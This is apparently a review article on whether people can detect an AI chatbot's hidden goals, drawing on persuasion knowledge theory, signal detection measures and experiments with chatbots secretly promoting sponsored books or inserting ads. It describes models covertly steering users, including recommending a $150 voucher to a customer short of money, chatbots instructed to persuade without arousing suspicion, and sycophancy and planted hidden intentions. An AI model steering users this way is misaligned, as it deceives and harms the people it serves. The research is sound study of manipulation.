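# Can people learn to infer an AI agent's goals from its dialogue?

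## What it means to infer an agent's goal, and how success is measured

Inferring an AI agent's goal from its dialogue means working out, from the conversation alone, what outcome its replies push towards. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT which phone to buy, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or how to word a complaint. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies. An assistant often works for a business such as a shop, bank or airline, which takes a model from its developer, puts it on a website and tells it how to behave. The user sees the replies but none of these arrangements.

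Inferring an AI agent's goal matters most when the goal is hidden, meaning that the agent works towards an outcome that nobody has disclosed to its user. Here, an agent has a goal if its replies lean towards one outcome and would lean towards another under different instructions or training, whether or not the agent wants anything.

### Where a hidden goal comes from

The simplest source of an agent's goal is a written instruction. The operator, the business or person who deploys a model, gives it standing instructions called the system prompt, which the user normally cannot see. Much of a system prompt covers routine details, such as the company's name and the tone to take, but one more sentence can give the assistant the goal of selling something to the user.

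Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, illustrate this with an airline customer from their large set of test conversations. The customer can take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund, and writes that money is extremely tight. Without a sales instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 sampled answers. When the researchers told the same model to promote the voucher, it replied, "I'd strongly suggest taking the $150 travel voucher", and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. The instruction can be as short as "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to", followed by the option the operator prefers. In a stricter version, the model must also hide the objective and write as a neutral, balanced adviser would.

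An assistant that obeys such a prompt is working as designed, because AI companies build their models to take instructions from the businesses that deploy them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, described a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, from developers (called operators here) and from users. The problem in the airline case is that the operator's instruction conflicts with the customer's interest, and only the operator knows it. The agent then steers the user, which means it moves them towards its goal by what it says, leaves out or emphasises.

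Training can produce a goal that no operator wrote down. Developers commonly refine a model by having people judge its replies and rewarding the kind they prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the reward can favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when unwarranted. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) write that what they call hidden intentions can arise from such side effects of training, or can be planted on purpose by someone who tampers with the training data or secretly trains the model further.

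How a researcher can check a user's guess depends on where the goal came from. The voucher goal is stated in a system prompt, so the researcher can compare the guess with that sentence. Sycophancy comes from training and has no such sentence to compare with. "It wanted my approval" is an outsider's description of what the training favoured, and whether to mark it correct is partly a matter of judgement.

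### What a user has to go on

The text of an assistant's replies gives the customer clues to its goal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of shopping assistants that recommend books, lists eleven tactics that a suspicious customer might look for. Six promote a book, for instance with superlatives, appeals to its popularity or a story about how well it suits the customer. The other five make the alternatives less appealing. A model may attach caveats to a rival book, compare it unfavourably with another, or describe it so flatly that the description reads like a genre label. The order of the recommendations is another clue, since an assistant can place the favoured book first.

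Readers find most of these clues by comparing parts of an answer. A flat sentence about a refund is some evidence of the agent's goal when it appears beside a warm paragraph about a voucher, but not on its own. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to know what the answer should include. For example, a customer who has never held a travel voucher will not notice that the answer leaves out its expiry date.

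Two other clues appear only over several turns. One is persistence, as when the customer asks for the refund and the assistant's next reply offers the voucher again with a new argument. The other is consistency across questions. Suppose the assistant recommends the voucher because money is tight, and the customer then opens a new chat and claims to have plenty of money. If the assistant still recommends the voucher, now because money is no object, it evidently chose the recommendation first and the reason afterwards. Jiang and colleagues make a similar comparison in a controlled way, using pairs of customer messages that differ in a single sentence ("Money is extremely tight for me right now" against "Money is not an issue for me right now").

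Few customers run experiments on an airline's chat assistant, though, and an assistant that passed such a test could still have a hidden agenda. Srivastav and colleagues warn that a hidden agenda may appear only with certain phrasings, with certain kinds of user, or sporadically across conversations.

Even a reader who catches every clue in a reply may not be able to identify the goal behind it, because one fluent reply fits many goals. The airline's answer would follow from an instruction to sell vouchers, to cut cash refunds, or to keep customers flying with the company. A sycophantic model might write the same words to a customer who had hinted at another trip, and a model with no instruction to sell anything might write them out of poor judgement. Because models also push options on their own, Jiang and colleagues treat deciding whether an operator's goal lay behind a push as a separate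 task from finding the push. If the airline had wanted customers to take the refund, its hidden goal would have coincided with good advice, and the reply might have shown no trace of it.

### Four things that can go right

"Can people tell?" is really four questions. Each has its own measure, and a good score on one promises little about the rest.

| Outcome | Meaning | How to measure it | Success in the airline case |
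|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reporting that the agent was steering at all | Ask whether the assistant favoured or pushed anything | "It was pushing something" |
| Goal identification | Correctly naming what the agent was steering towards | Ask what the assistant was trying to bring about | "It wanted me to take the voucher" |
| Discrimination | Telling agents with a hidden goal from agents without one | Ask "Did this assistant have a hidden goal?" about agents of both kinds | Flags the voucher-seller and clears an honest assistant |
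| Resistance | Not being moved by the steering, noticed or not | Compare choices or beliefs with those of people who met no steering | Takes the refund |

A customer who distrusts every airline will notice the push, but would also have reported one from an honest assistant. Another may see exactly what the assistant is doing and take the voucher anyway, to get the matter over with. A third skims the chat and asks for the $420 because the rent is due, and so resists the push without noticing it.

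Asking "Which product did the assistant promote?" reveals that it promoted one, which can spoil the measurement. Salvi and colleagues therefore wait until the shopping is over, ask participants whether they perceived any bias or promotional steering, and ask only those who say yes to identify the promoted products. They treat the book each person chose as a separate outcome. Their main detection score is the proportion of the named products that were actually sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias. This score combines noticing bias with identifying the goal, so a low value might mean that participants noticed nothing, or that they sensed a push but named the wrong book. The paper also reports the two components, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

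Researchers must also decide in advance how exact a correct answer has to be. "The voucher", "saving the airline money" and "its own company's interests" all correctly describe the goal of the airline's assistant, and a lenient marker will count far more people as having identified the goal than a strict one will.

Resistance to steering cannot be measured from one person's choice, because a customer who accepts the voucher may have wanted one all along. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to steering and non-steering agents and compare the groups. When the agent is trying to influence an opinion rather than a purchase, they usually measure belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief from before to after the conversation.

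### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Psychologists typically measure discrimination using signal detection theory. They first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone, and later to lie detection, jury verdicts and medical diagnosis. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the method. Here the "signal" is a hidden goal. A hit is a correct judgement that an agent has a hidden goal, and a false alarm is a judgement that an honest agent has one.

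In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 conversations involve an agent with a hidden goal, a base rate of 5%. A reader judges all 1,000 with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The reader correctly flags 35 of the 50 agents with hidden goals and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 honest ones. Of the 225 agents flagged, only 35, or about 16%, have a hidden goal.

The general formula, which Srivastav and colleagues apply to automatic detectors, is:

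share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 50%, the same reader would be right in about 78% of alarms, with no change in ability. An experiment that gives half its participants a steering agent can therefore make human judgement look much more useful than it would be where such agents are rare. Plain accuracy is also a poor guide, because at a 5% base rate the reader judges 79.5% of the conversations correctly, while somebody who trusts every assistant without reading anything scores 95%.

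Now suppose the reader attends a lecture on manipulative chatbots, and their hit rate rises to 90%. Their false-alarm rate also rises, to 50%. The reader now catches 45 of the 50 steering agents but accuses 475 of the 950 honest ones, so fewer than 9% of the alarms are right.

Signal detection theory explains what happened. Every conversation arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reader says "hidden goal" once the suspicion passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Steering agents arouse more suspicion on average than other agents, but the ranges overlap, so lowering the criterion raises both hits and false alarms. To raise hits without also raising false alarms, a reader has to get better at telling the two kinds of agent apart.

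The measure of that difference is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion that the two kinds of agent arouse, in standard deviations. To compute it, one converts each rate into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Before the lecture this gives 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37 using unrounded z-scores. Afterwards it gives 1.28 − 0, or 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell the agents apart, so the reader had some ability at the start and has very slightly less now. The criterion has moved a long way. Stanislaw and Todorov measure it with c, the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed. It drops from 0.16, a faint leaning towards "honest", to −0.64, a marked leaning towards "hidden goal". The lecture made the reader more suspicious without improving their ability to tell the agents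 apart. A reader who learned nothing and merely lowered the threshold until they judged half of the honest agents to have hidden goals would have reached a hit rate of 91%, about the same as this reader's.

If the hit rate rose to 90% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, that would be a real improvement, with a d′ of 2.12. Even then, only 45 of 235 alarms, about 19%, would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at this base rate and hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 5%.

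The d′ formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of agent, and yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption. Some researchers therefore ask for a rating, say from 1 (certainly honest) to 6 (certainly has a hidden goal). They can then treat each point on the scale as a possible criterion, plot hits against false alarms for all of them and measure the area under the curve. This area is the AUROC, a common score in tests of automatic detectors. It equals the chance of picking out the steering agent from a pair with one of each kind, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The reader's AUROC is roughly 83% before the lecture and 82% after it.

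A study can measure discrimination only if it includes honest agents, because without them it has no false-alarm rate. Suppose every participant talks to a steering agent and 70% report a hidden goal. If they would also have reported one for 20% of honest agents, their d′ is 1.37. If they would have done so for 70%, their d′ is zero and their reports reflect only prejudice. A study without honest agents can't distinguish these two cases. The book-shopping experiment has this limit because Salvi and colleagues promoted a random fifth of the books in all five conditions. Their design can show who noticed and which books people named, but not whether shoppers can tell a promoting assistant from an impartial one.

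Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, make the equivalent point about misinformation. They argue that anyone who tests whether a lesson lowers belief in fake news must also test how it affects belief in true news. They add that rejecting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood, as when someone rejects sound evidence for a vaccine. On a smaller scale, an airline customer who has learned to distrust every assistant may reject the honest one that recommends the $420 option.

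The honest agent must also match the steering agent in style. If it is terse and neutral while the steering agent is warm and opinionated, participants can score well by telling enthusiasm from dullness. In the laboratory, the natural control is the same model answering the same question without the sales instruction, but with sycophancy there is no instruction to remove. Srivastav and colleagues observe that there is no agreed picture of manipulation-free behaviour in deployed systems, because the line between helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation and covert manipulation shifts with the user, the subject and the history of the conversation. A customer who suspects a real airline's assistant may be right, but without the system prompt an outsider often can't tell whether the suspicion was a hit or a false alarm.

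## What persuasion theory predicts about people facing a chatbot

Signal detection theory takes a reader's suspicion as given and doesn't explain what arouses it. Consumer psychologists have studied that question for more than thirty years, mostly with salespeople and advertisements. They usually start from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics.

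### The persuasion knowledge model

The model describes an agent who tries to persuade a target. Both have goals. For example, a car dealer wants to sell the car on the forecourt, while the buyer wants a reliable car at a fair price. The buyer takes as active a part in the exchange as the dealer does.

The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject being discussed, such as the fact that travel vouchers expire. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as the fact that airlines would rather not pay out cash. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics people use, how those tactics work on the mind, whether they are fair, and what someone who uses them probably wants. For example, an airline customer with good persuasion knowledge knows that sellers like to turn a buyer's worry into a reason to buy. People build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, partly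 by persuading others.

Knowledge about persuasion has no effect until people apply it. Friestad and Wright describe a "change of meaning", which happens when someone comes to see an act as a persuasion tactic. For example, a customer at first takes "I'd strongly suggest taking the $150 travel voucher" as advice. Once the customer realizes that the airline may have told its assistant to promote vouchers, they see the same words as a sales pitch and revise their opinion of both the voucher and the assistant.

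The target's response is called coping, and it need not mean rejection. A customer who sees through the voucher pitch may insist on the refund, bargain for a larger voucher, or decide that a voucher suits them anyway. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies, found that persuasion knowledge usually makes people cope more and lowers their opinion of the marketer, but that results vary considerably. In four studies, *Beyond Skepticism* showed that people who draw on their persuasion knowledge can find a message more credible, as when a customer who knows how sales pitches work recognises a fair one.

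### When people suspect a motive

In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) offered an explanation for why people who know about sales tactics still fall for them. They argued that consumers use their persuasion knowledge only after inferring that a motive to persuade may lie behind a salesperson's behavior. That inference depends on how accessible the motive is, or how readily it comes to mind, and on how much mental capacity the customer has free. A compliment on a jacket suggests a motive more readily before the customer has paid than after. Mental capacity matters because a pleasant first impression forms automatically, while working out the motive behind the salesperson's behavior takes effort.

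Campbell and Kirmani's experiments compared targets, who were busy with a sales encounter, with observers who had nothing else to do. When an ulterior motive was highly accessible, both groups used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less accessible, the targets were less likely than the observers to do so, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere. Distraction therefore does the most harm when the steering is subtle.

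### Advertisements that look like articles

The closest precedent for a chatbot with a hidden goal may be native advertising, in which a company pays a newspaper to publish content that imitates the news stories around it. Often only a small label discloses the payment. Like a user of such a chatbot, the reader sees text that serves a commercial goal but seems to come from a neutral source.

Few readers recognise sponsored articles as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), in *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, surveyed 800 US adults, most of whom read an article about online banking sponsored by Bank of America. The researchers then asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where and why the person thought so. About 48% of all participants said yes, including members of a small control group who had seen an ordinary display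 advertisement. But only 9% of those who read the sponsored article identified it as advertising, even though the coders accepted answers as loose as "it seemed like it was promoting the company". The true figure could be somewhat higher because, as the researchers acknowledge, some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean only banners.

Two earlier experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans produced similar rates. In the first, 17 of 242 people (7%) recognised a sponsored article as advertising, and in the second, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17% did, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Between 40% and 90% of readers looked at the label, depending on its position on the page, so many evidently looked at it without concluding that the article was an advertisement. Amazeen and Muddiman,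 in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, also found that readers had difficulty recognising native advertising, although a form of inoculation made recognition more likely.

In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, the label "paid advertisement from" followed by the sponsor's name multiplied the odds that readers recognised the advertisement by 3.7 compared with "partner content", and a more prominent label roughly doubled them. Younger and better-educated readers were also more likely to recognise it. Those who did rated the publisher's credibility at 3.92 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among those who did not. This fits a change of meaning but does not prove one, because the experiment did not randomly assign recognition, and the readers who recognised the advertisement may have been more critical to begin with.

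Random assignment is possible with the label itself. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure. They split persuasion knowledge into two parts: recognising that the content is advertising, and understanding that it is meant to sell something or change people's minds. Disclosure raised both by about the same amount, with average correlations of 0.255 and 0.257 (on this measure 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The two parts had different consequences:

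| Effect of | On memory of the brand | On attitude to the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising advertising | 0.363 | −0.023 (not significant) |
| Understanding the intent to persuade | 0.054 (not significant) | −0.326 |

Readers who only recognised an advertisement remembered the brand better and liked it no less, while those who understood the content's purpose liked the brand less. These results come from a statistical model fitted to pooled correlations, so the causal order is assumed, and some of the correlations rest on only three or four estimates. Still, the results give a reason to expect that noticing a persuasion attempt and understanding its purpose will affect people differently.

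The same meta-analysis supports two other parts of the theory. Disclosures helped adults recognise advertising (0.300) but hardly helped children and adolescents (0.019), as one would expect if persuasion knowledge takes years to acquire. Disclosures also damaged the brand more when they came after the content (−0.348) than when they came at other times (−0.048). A change of meaning would produce this difference, because the reader has already taken the content at face value and now has to reinterpret it.

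### What carries over to a machine

Friestad and Wright developed their model with human persuaders in mind. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, argue that the model therefore misses features specific to AI agents, such as the ability to adapt their own personality or retrieve large amounts of information. These differences mostly make it harder for users to infer an agent's goal.

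Users' biggest gap is in agent knowledge. A shopper knows roughly how salespeople earn their living, and what they learn about one applies to the next. Experience with chatbots helps much less, because a system prompt can direct the same model to serve the customer on one website and to meet a sales target on another. Some users may also assume that a machine has nothing to gain. The imbalance grows during the conversation because the agent gains information about the user, as the airline's assistant did when the customer mentioned being short of money.

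The party that profits from a chatbot's recommendation is also not always the one speaking. This matters little on an airline's own website, where the logo at the top of the page shows who profits, but a general-purpose assistant that recommends an airline gives no such reminder. Isaac and Calder (2023) argue in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* that the persuasion knowledge model now has to include what consumers know about how media carry marketing, and the cues that bring this knowledge to mind. With a chatbot, consumers would first need to know that companies can pay for its recommendations.

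A text chat has no face or tone of voice, so users miss cues they might notice in a human salesperson, such as a forced smile or sudden eagerness. It is unclear how much this hinders them in inferring the chatbot's goals, since a fluent salesperson may reveal little through such cues and users can reread a written reply.

A chat could either limit or preserve the mental capacity people need to infer an agent's goals. Users have to read, type, remember what they came for and make a decision, which makes them busy targets in Campbell and Kirmani's sense. But nobody is there to hurry them, and they can stop to think whenever they like. Only experiments can show whether users do stop.

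### Persuasion knowledge measured with chatbots

Chatbot studies from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, and their results are mixed. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. It introduced itself to some as "Jessie" and to others as "Jessie [bot]". People who believed they were talking to a human were more likely to donate. Those who saw only the name "Jessie" but decided it was a bot were the least likely to donate.

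That last group might have experienced a change of meaning, in which they came to see a friendly chat as a trick. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the result to the unease that almost-human machines can cause. Neither explanation is secure, because the participants formed their own beliefs about Jessie, and people who spot bots may also tend to give less. Jessie also asked for the donation outright, so the experiment concerns people's beliefs about the speaker, not their ability to work out its goal. Jessie made its appeals in a fixed order, and today's models are far more flexible.

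Ischen (2022) came closer to measuring goal inference in the doctoral thesis *Persuasive agents*. In one experiment, users identified an intent to persuade or sell to the same extent whether the agent wrote or spoke. This is weak evidence about whether tone reveals intent, since the synthetic voices of that period had little tone. In other experiments, conversational agents were about as persuasive as interactive websites.

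A student thesis, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model as a Determinant of Trust in Chatbot Adoption* (2023), tested the three kinds of knowledge directly in an online experiment with 134 people. Trust in chatbots was strongly related to agent knowledge, weakly related to topic knowledge, and unrelated to persuasion knowledge. Giving the chatbot human-like features changed none of this. The null result for persuasion knowledge is hard to interpret, partly because a study with 134 participants has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 and will often miss a smaller one. People who know a great deal about persuasion may also not have thought to apply that knowledge to a chatbot, which Campbell and Kirmani would expect when no motive comes to mind.

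More recent evidence suggests that people apply persuasion knowledge to a chatbot once they are told its motive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice stating the chatbot's purpose raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. The average effect of sponsorship disclosure in Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis converts to roughly the same size. People told about a chatbot's aim seem to react much as readers do when told about a sponsor. It remains unclear whether they would have worked out the aim by themselves.

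### Predictions that experiments can test

If chatbots resemble native advertising, few users will notice without help that a chatbot is steering them. The 7% to 17% recognition rates for native advertising are a rough guide at best. Users of a chatbot with a hidden goal have no label to find, as those readers did, although a chatbot also talks for longer and can keep returning to the option it promotes, which gives users more chances to notice. If far more than 17% of users noticed, it would mean that a conversation reveals more than an article does, or that the researchers' questions aroused the suspicion they were meant to measure.

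For a sharper test based on accessibility, an experimenter could show people the same conversation under an airline's logo and under an independent travel adviser's. Campbell and Kirmani's account implies that more people will report steering when they see the airline's logo. If their answers depended entirely on the logo, people would be inferring the goal from the setting and getting little from the dialogue.

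Someone who reads a finished transcript should infer the agent's goals better than someone taking part in the conversation, because the reader, like the unbusy observer, has no task to complete and no replies to write. This advantage should be greatest when the agent's steering is subtle. Experiments in which people judge transcripts may therefore overestimate what users notice during their own conversations.

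Merely noticing that a chatbot's reply is some kind of advertising should give users little protection. Eisend and colleagues' results suggest that users will resist more if they understand what the chatbot is trying to get them to do. Even then, their opinion of the product may change more than their behaviour. Across 19 data sets, disclosure had no significant effect on people's intention to buy or otherwise act in the brand's favour.

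The theory predicts much less about how well people can tell dishonest assistants from honest ones. A typical persuasion knowledge questionnaire measures how strongly the target believes that someone tried to persuade them, so a person who suspects everybody will score high. The disclosure studies cannot correct for this because they compare labelled with unlabelled sponsored content, which gives no false-alarm rate. Anything that makes a motive come to mind more easily, such as a news story about chatbots that take commissions, should raise suspicion of honest assistants too. It is not known whether it raises suspicion of dishonest ones more.

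Sycophancy should be the hardest goal to infer. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Most people know flattery as a tactic used by people who want something. A chatbot that praises a user's business plan has no product to sell and no obvious reason to flatter, so the user may never think of a motive that would make the praise a tactic.

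## Experiments in which the chatbot is secretly selling something

Selling should be one of the easier hidden goals to infer, because most people have dealt with salespeople, and a shopper who suspects an assistant of anything will probably suspect it of trying to sell something. Sales experiments are therefore a fairly easy test of whether people can infer an agent's goals. Even so, few readers in research on native advertising recognised sponsored articles as advertising, which gives little reason for optimism.

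### An online bookshop with sponsored titles

The fullest evidence comes from the bookshop experiment that Salvi and colleagues ran in January and February 2026. The 2,012 participants were all Americans who read e-books in a typical week, and three-quarters of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards.

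The shop's software secretly made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored". A sponsored book was therefore no more likely than any other to suit the shopper, and somebody choosing blindly would have ended up with one 20% of the time. The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- a search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results
- a neutral chatbot that listed a sponsored book first among five but showed the ordinary catalogue description of each
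- a persuading chatbot, which the researchers instructed to push the sponsored book hard and never to admit it
- a labelled chatbot, which pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them
- a concealing chatbot, which had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion and to describe all the books at similar length

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), and the choice of model made no significant difference within any version. The table's last column shows the combined detection score explained earlier, which gives zero to anyone who reported no bias.

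| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct share of the books named, among those who reported bias | Combined detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

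Of the shoppers who used the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% of those who used a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade. Chance could explain that difference. When the chatbot was told to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and even the concealing chatbot reached nearly twice the search page's rate.

Salvi and colleagues also analysed what the models wrote about each book. The persuading chatbot spent 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals. Software could easily detect this difference, but shoppers have no reason to count words. The chatbot also almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language. Because nearly every shopper saw this praise, it could not explain why only some chose a sponsored book. The way the chatbot described the rival books predicted shoppers' choices better. Shoppers were most likely to pick the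 sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the others or described them flatly.

The models chose these tactics as each conversation developed, so the association may partly reflect differences between shoppers. If the tactics did sway shoppers, they worked largely in ways that are hard to notice, because a flat description looks suspicious only beside a warm one. The concealing chatbot mostly removed this contrast. Rival books received flat descriptions 42 percentage points more often than sponsored books in the persuading version, but only 8 points more often in the concealing version.

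Steering also did not make the shopping unpleasant. Users of the persuading chatbot rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as users of the neutral chatbot, while users of the search page rated theirs 3.85.

### Shoppers who noticed usually named the right books

Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuading chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. On average, 80.1% of the books that these people then named were indeed sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives the combined score:

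0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

Shoppers scored low mainly because most of them didn't notice the bias. If everyone who noticed it had named only sponsored books, the score would have risen from 17.9% to 22.3%. If everyone had noticed it and named books as accurately as this minority did, the score would have been 80.1%. Users of the concealing chatbot also seldom reported bias, but when they did, they were correct for 68% of the books they named.

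The 80.1% figure probably overstates how well participants could infer the assistant's goal. They picked out the favoured books from a list of everything the assistant had recommended, which is easier than recalling them. Only participants who noticed the bias were asked to do this, and they were probably the more attentive shoppers, so the rest might have done worse. Participants also didn't have to explain why the assistant favoured those books, so someone who attributed the bias to a software quirk and never thought of a sponsor could still get full marks.

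It is also unclear how many of the 22.3% had actually detected bias. Every version of the shop promoted some books, so there was no honest assistant from which to measure a clean false-alarm rate. The closest substitute is the rate for the neutral chatbot. About 10.7% of its users reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. If those reports count as false alarms, d′ was 0.48 for users of the persuading chatbot and 0.19 for users of the concealing chatbot. The equivalent AUROCs are about 63% and 55%, where 50% is guessing.

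The criterion, c, is about 1.0 for the persuading chatbot, a strong bias towards "honest". So the shoppers were poor at telling the assistants apart and reluctant to accuse any of them. These calculations are rough, because listing a book first is a mild form of promotion and some of the 10.7% may have spotted it. With an impartial assistant for comparison, the shoppers' d′ might be somewhat higher.

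The warned shoppers' answers are harder to interpret. They had been told that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw labels throughout, yet only 39.9% reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the way the chatbot argued for them. But the shoppers were asked "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations, and people may not call it bias when a shop openly announces its promotions. The score of 35.1% therefore probably understates how many of them knew about the sponsorship.

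### Keeping the book or taking the cash

Before revealing anything, the researchers let each participant either keep the selected book or take a $1 bonus. They had offered $2 in a pilot, and almost everyone took the money.

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence of genuine conviction, arguing that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken cash instead. But most participants in every version, and nearly two-thirds overall, gave up their book for one dollar. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most of them cannot have cared much about theirs. Steered shoppers may have been as convinced as unsteered ones, or both groups may have been equally indifferent.

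The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again:

| Version | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealing chatbot | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The fall was significant for all four chatbots but not for the search page. Among users of the persuading chatbot, 26 people gave up a book they had just decided to keep, about one in six of those who had made that choice. Five switched the other way. This is close to a direct observation of what Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning, since only the shopper's knowledge of the motive had changed. The effect was modest, although the figures include shoppers who had chosen an unsponsored book and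 so had less to reconsider.

The warned shoppers changed their minds about as often as the others, even though they already knew that the chatbot would promote certain books and the labels had shown them which ones. Perhaps they had not realised how much the promotion shaped the chatbot's advice, or perhaps hearing a researcher use the word "manipulation" affected them in a way that the labels had not.

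### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People have less reason to suspect a sales motive when they ask a chatbot for a meal plan than when they visit a bookshop, where they know somebody wants to sell them a book. Companies have begun to put advertisements into general-purpose assistants.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*. They told 179 Americans that the task was to assess a chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then for whatever they liked. About a third had an ordinary chatbot. For the others, software guessed the user's interests from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and instructed the model to work it subtly into the answer. The model inserted a product about eight times per conversation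 on average. Half of the people who received these advertisements also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained one.

In the groups shown advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants said they had noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant explained, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Another noticed that the chatbot had put Marvel into a story but thought the mention was simply relevant. Users can evidently see a clue without noticing that they are being steered, as happened with the labels on sponsored articles.

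About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot why it was mentioning products, or told it to stop, than clicked on the link.

Participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Those who had the "Sponsored" link found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator who looked only at user ratings would therefore have a reason to leave the link out. The size of these differences is uncertain because Tang and colleagues split their participants between two models and had only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising. The group without advertisements could supply the false-alarm rate that the bookshop experiment lacks, but it had only 57 people, so the margin of error could be as large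 as 13 percentage points either way.

A newer study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests where in an answer people prefer an advertisement to be. It inserted the same advertisement into 258 conversations before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" label. Human judges compared the versions two at a time on questions such as which read more naturally, which made the advertisement easier to notice and which they preferred overall. The researchers turned the resulting 18,576 judgements into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 for each would mean no preference.

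| Position of the advertisement | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People liked the advertisement best inside the answer when it was unlabeled, but preferred it at the end when it was labeled. They seem to judge the same sentence by a different standard once they know somebody has paid for it.

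The judges knew they were comparing advertisements, so their preferences do not show whether an unsuspecting user would notice one, but they do show what a company might learn from asking its users. If a company adjusts unlabelled advertisements to please readers, it will tend to place them within the answer, where they look most like advice. A company that wants clicks has a reason to put them at the end instead, because the judges thought they would be more likely to click on an unlabelled advertisement there (0.325) than on one late in the answer (0.199).

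Ai and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with eight leading AI models, which would make such research much cheaper. The possible verdicts were the first version, the second version or a tie, and the best model agreed with the human verdict only about half the time. Even the most consistent model contradicted itself in roughly a quarter of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

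### Recognising the steering and still following it

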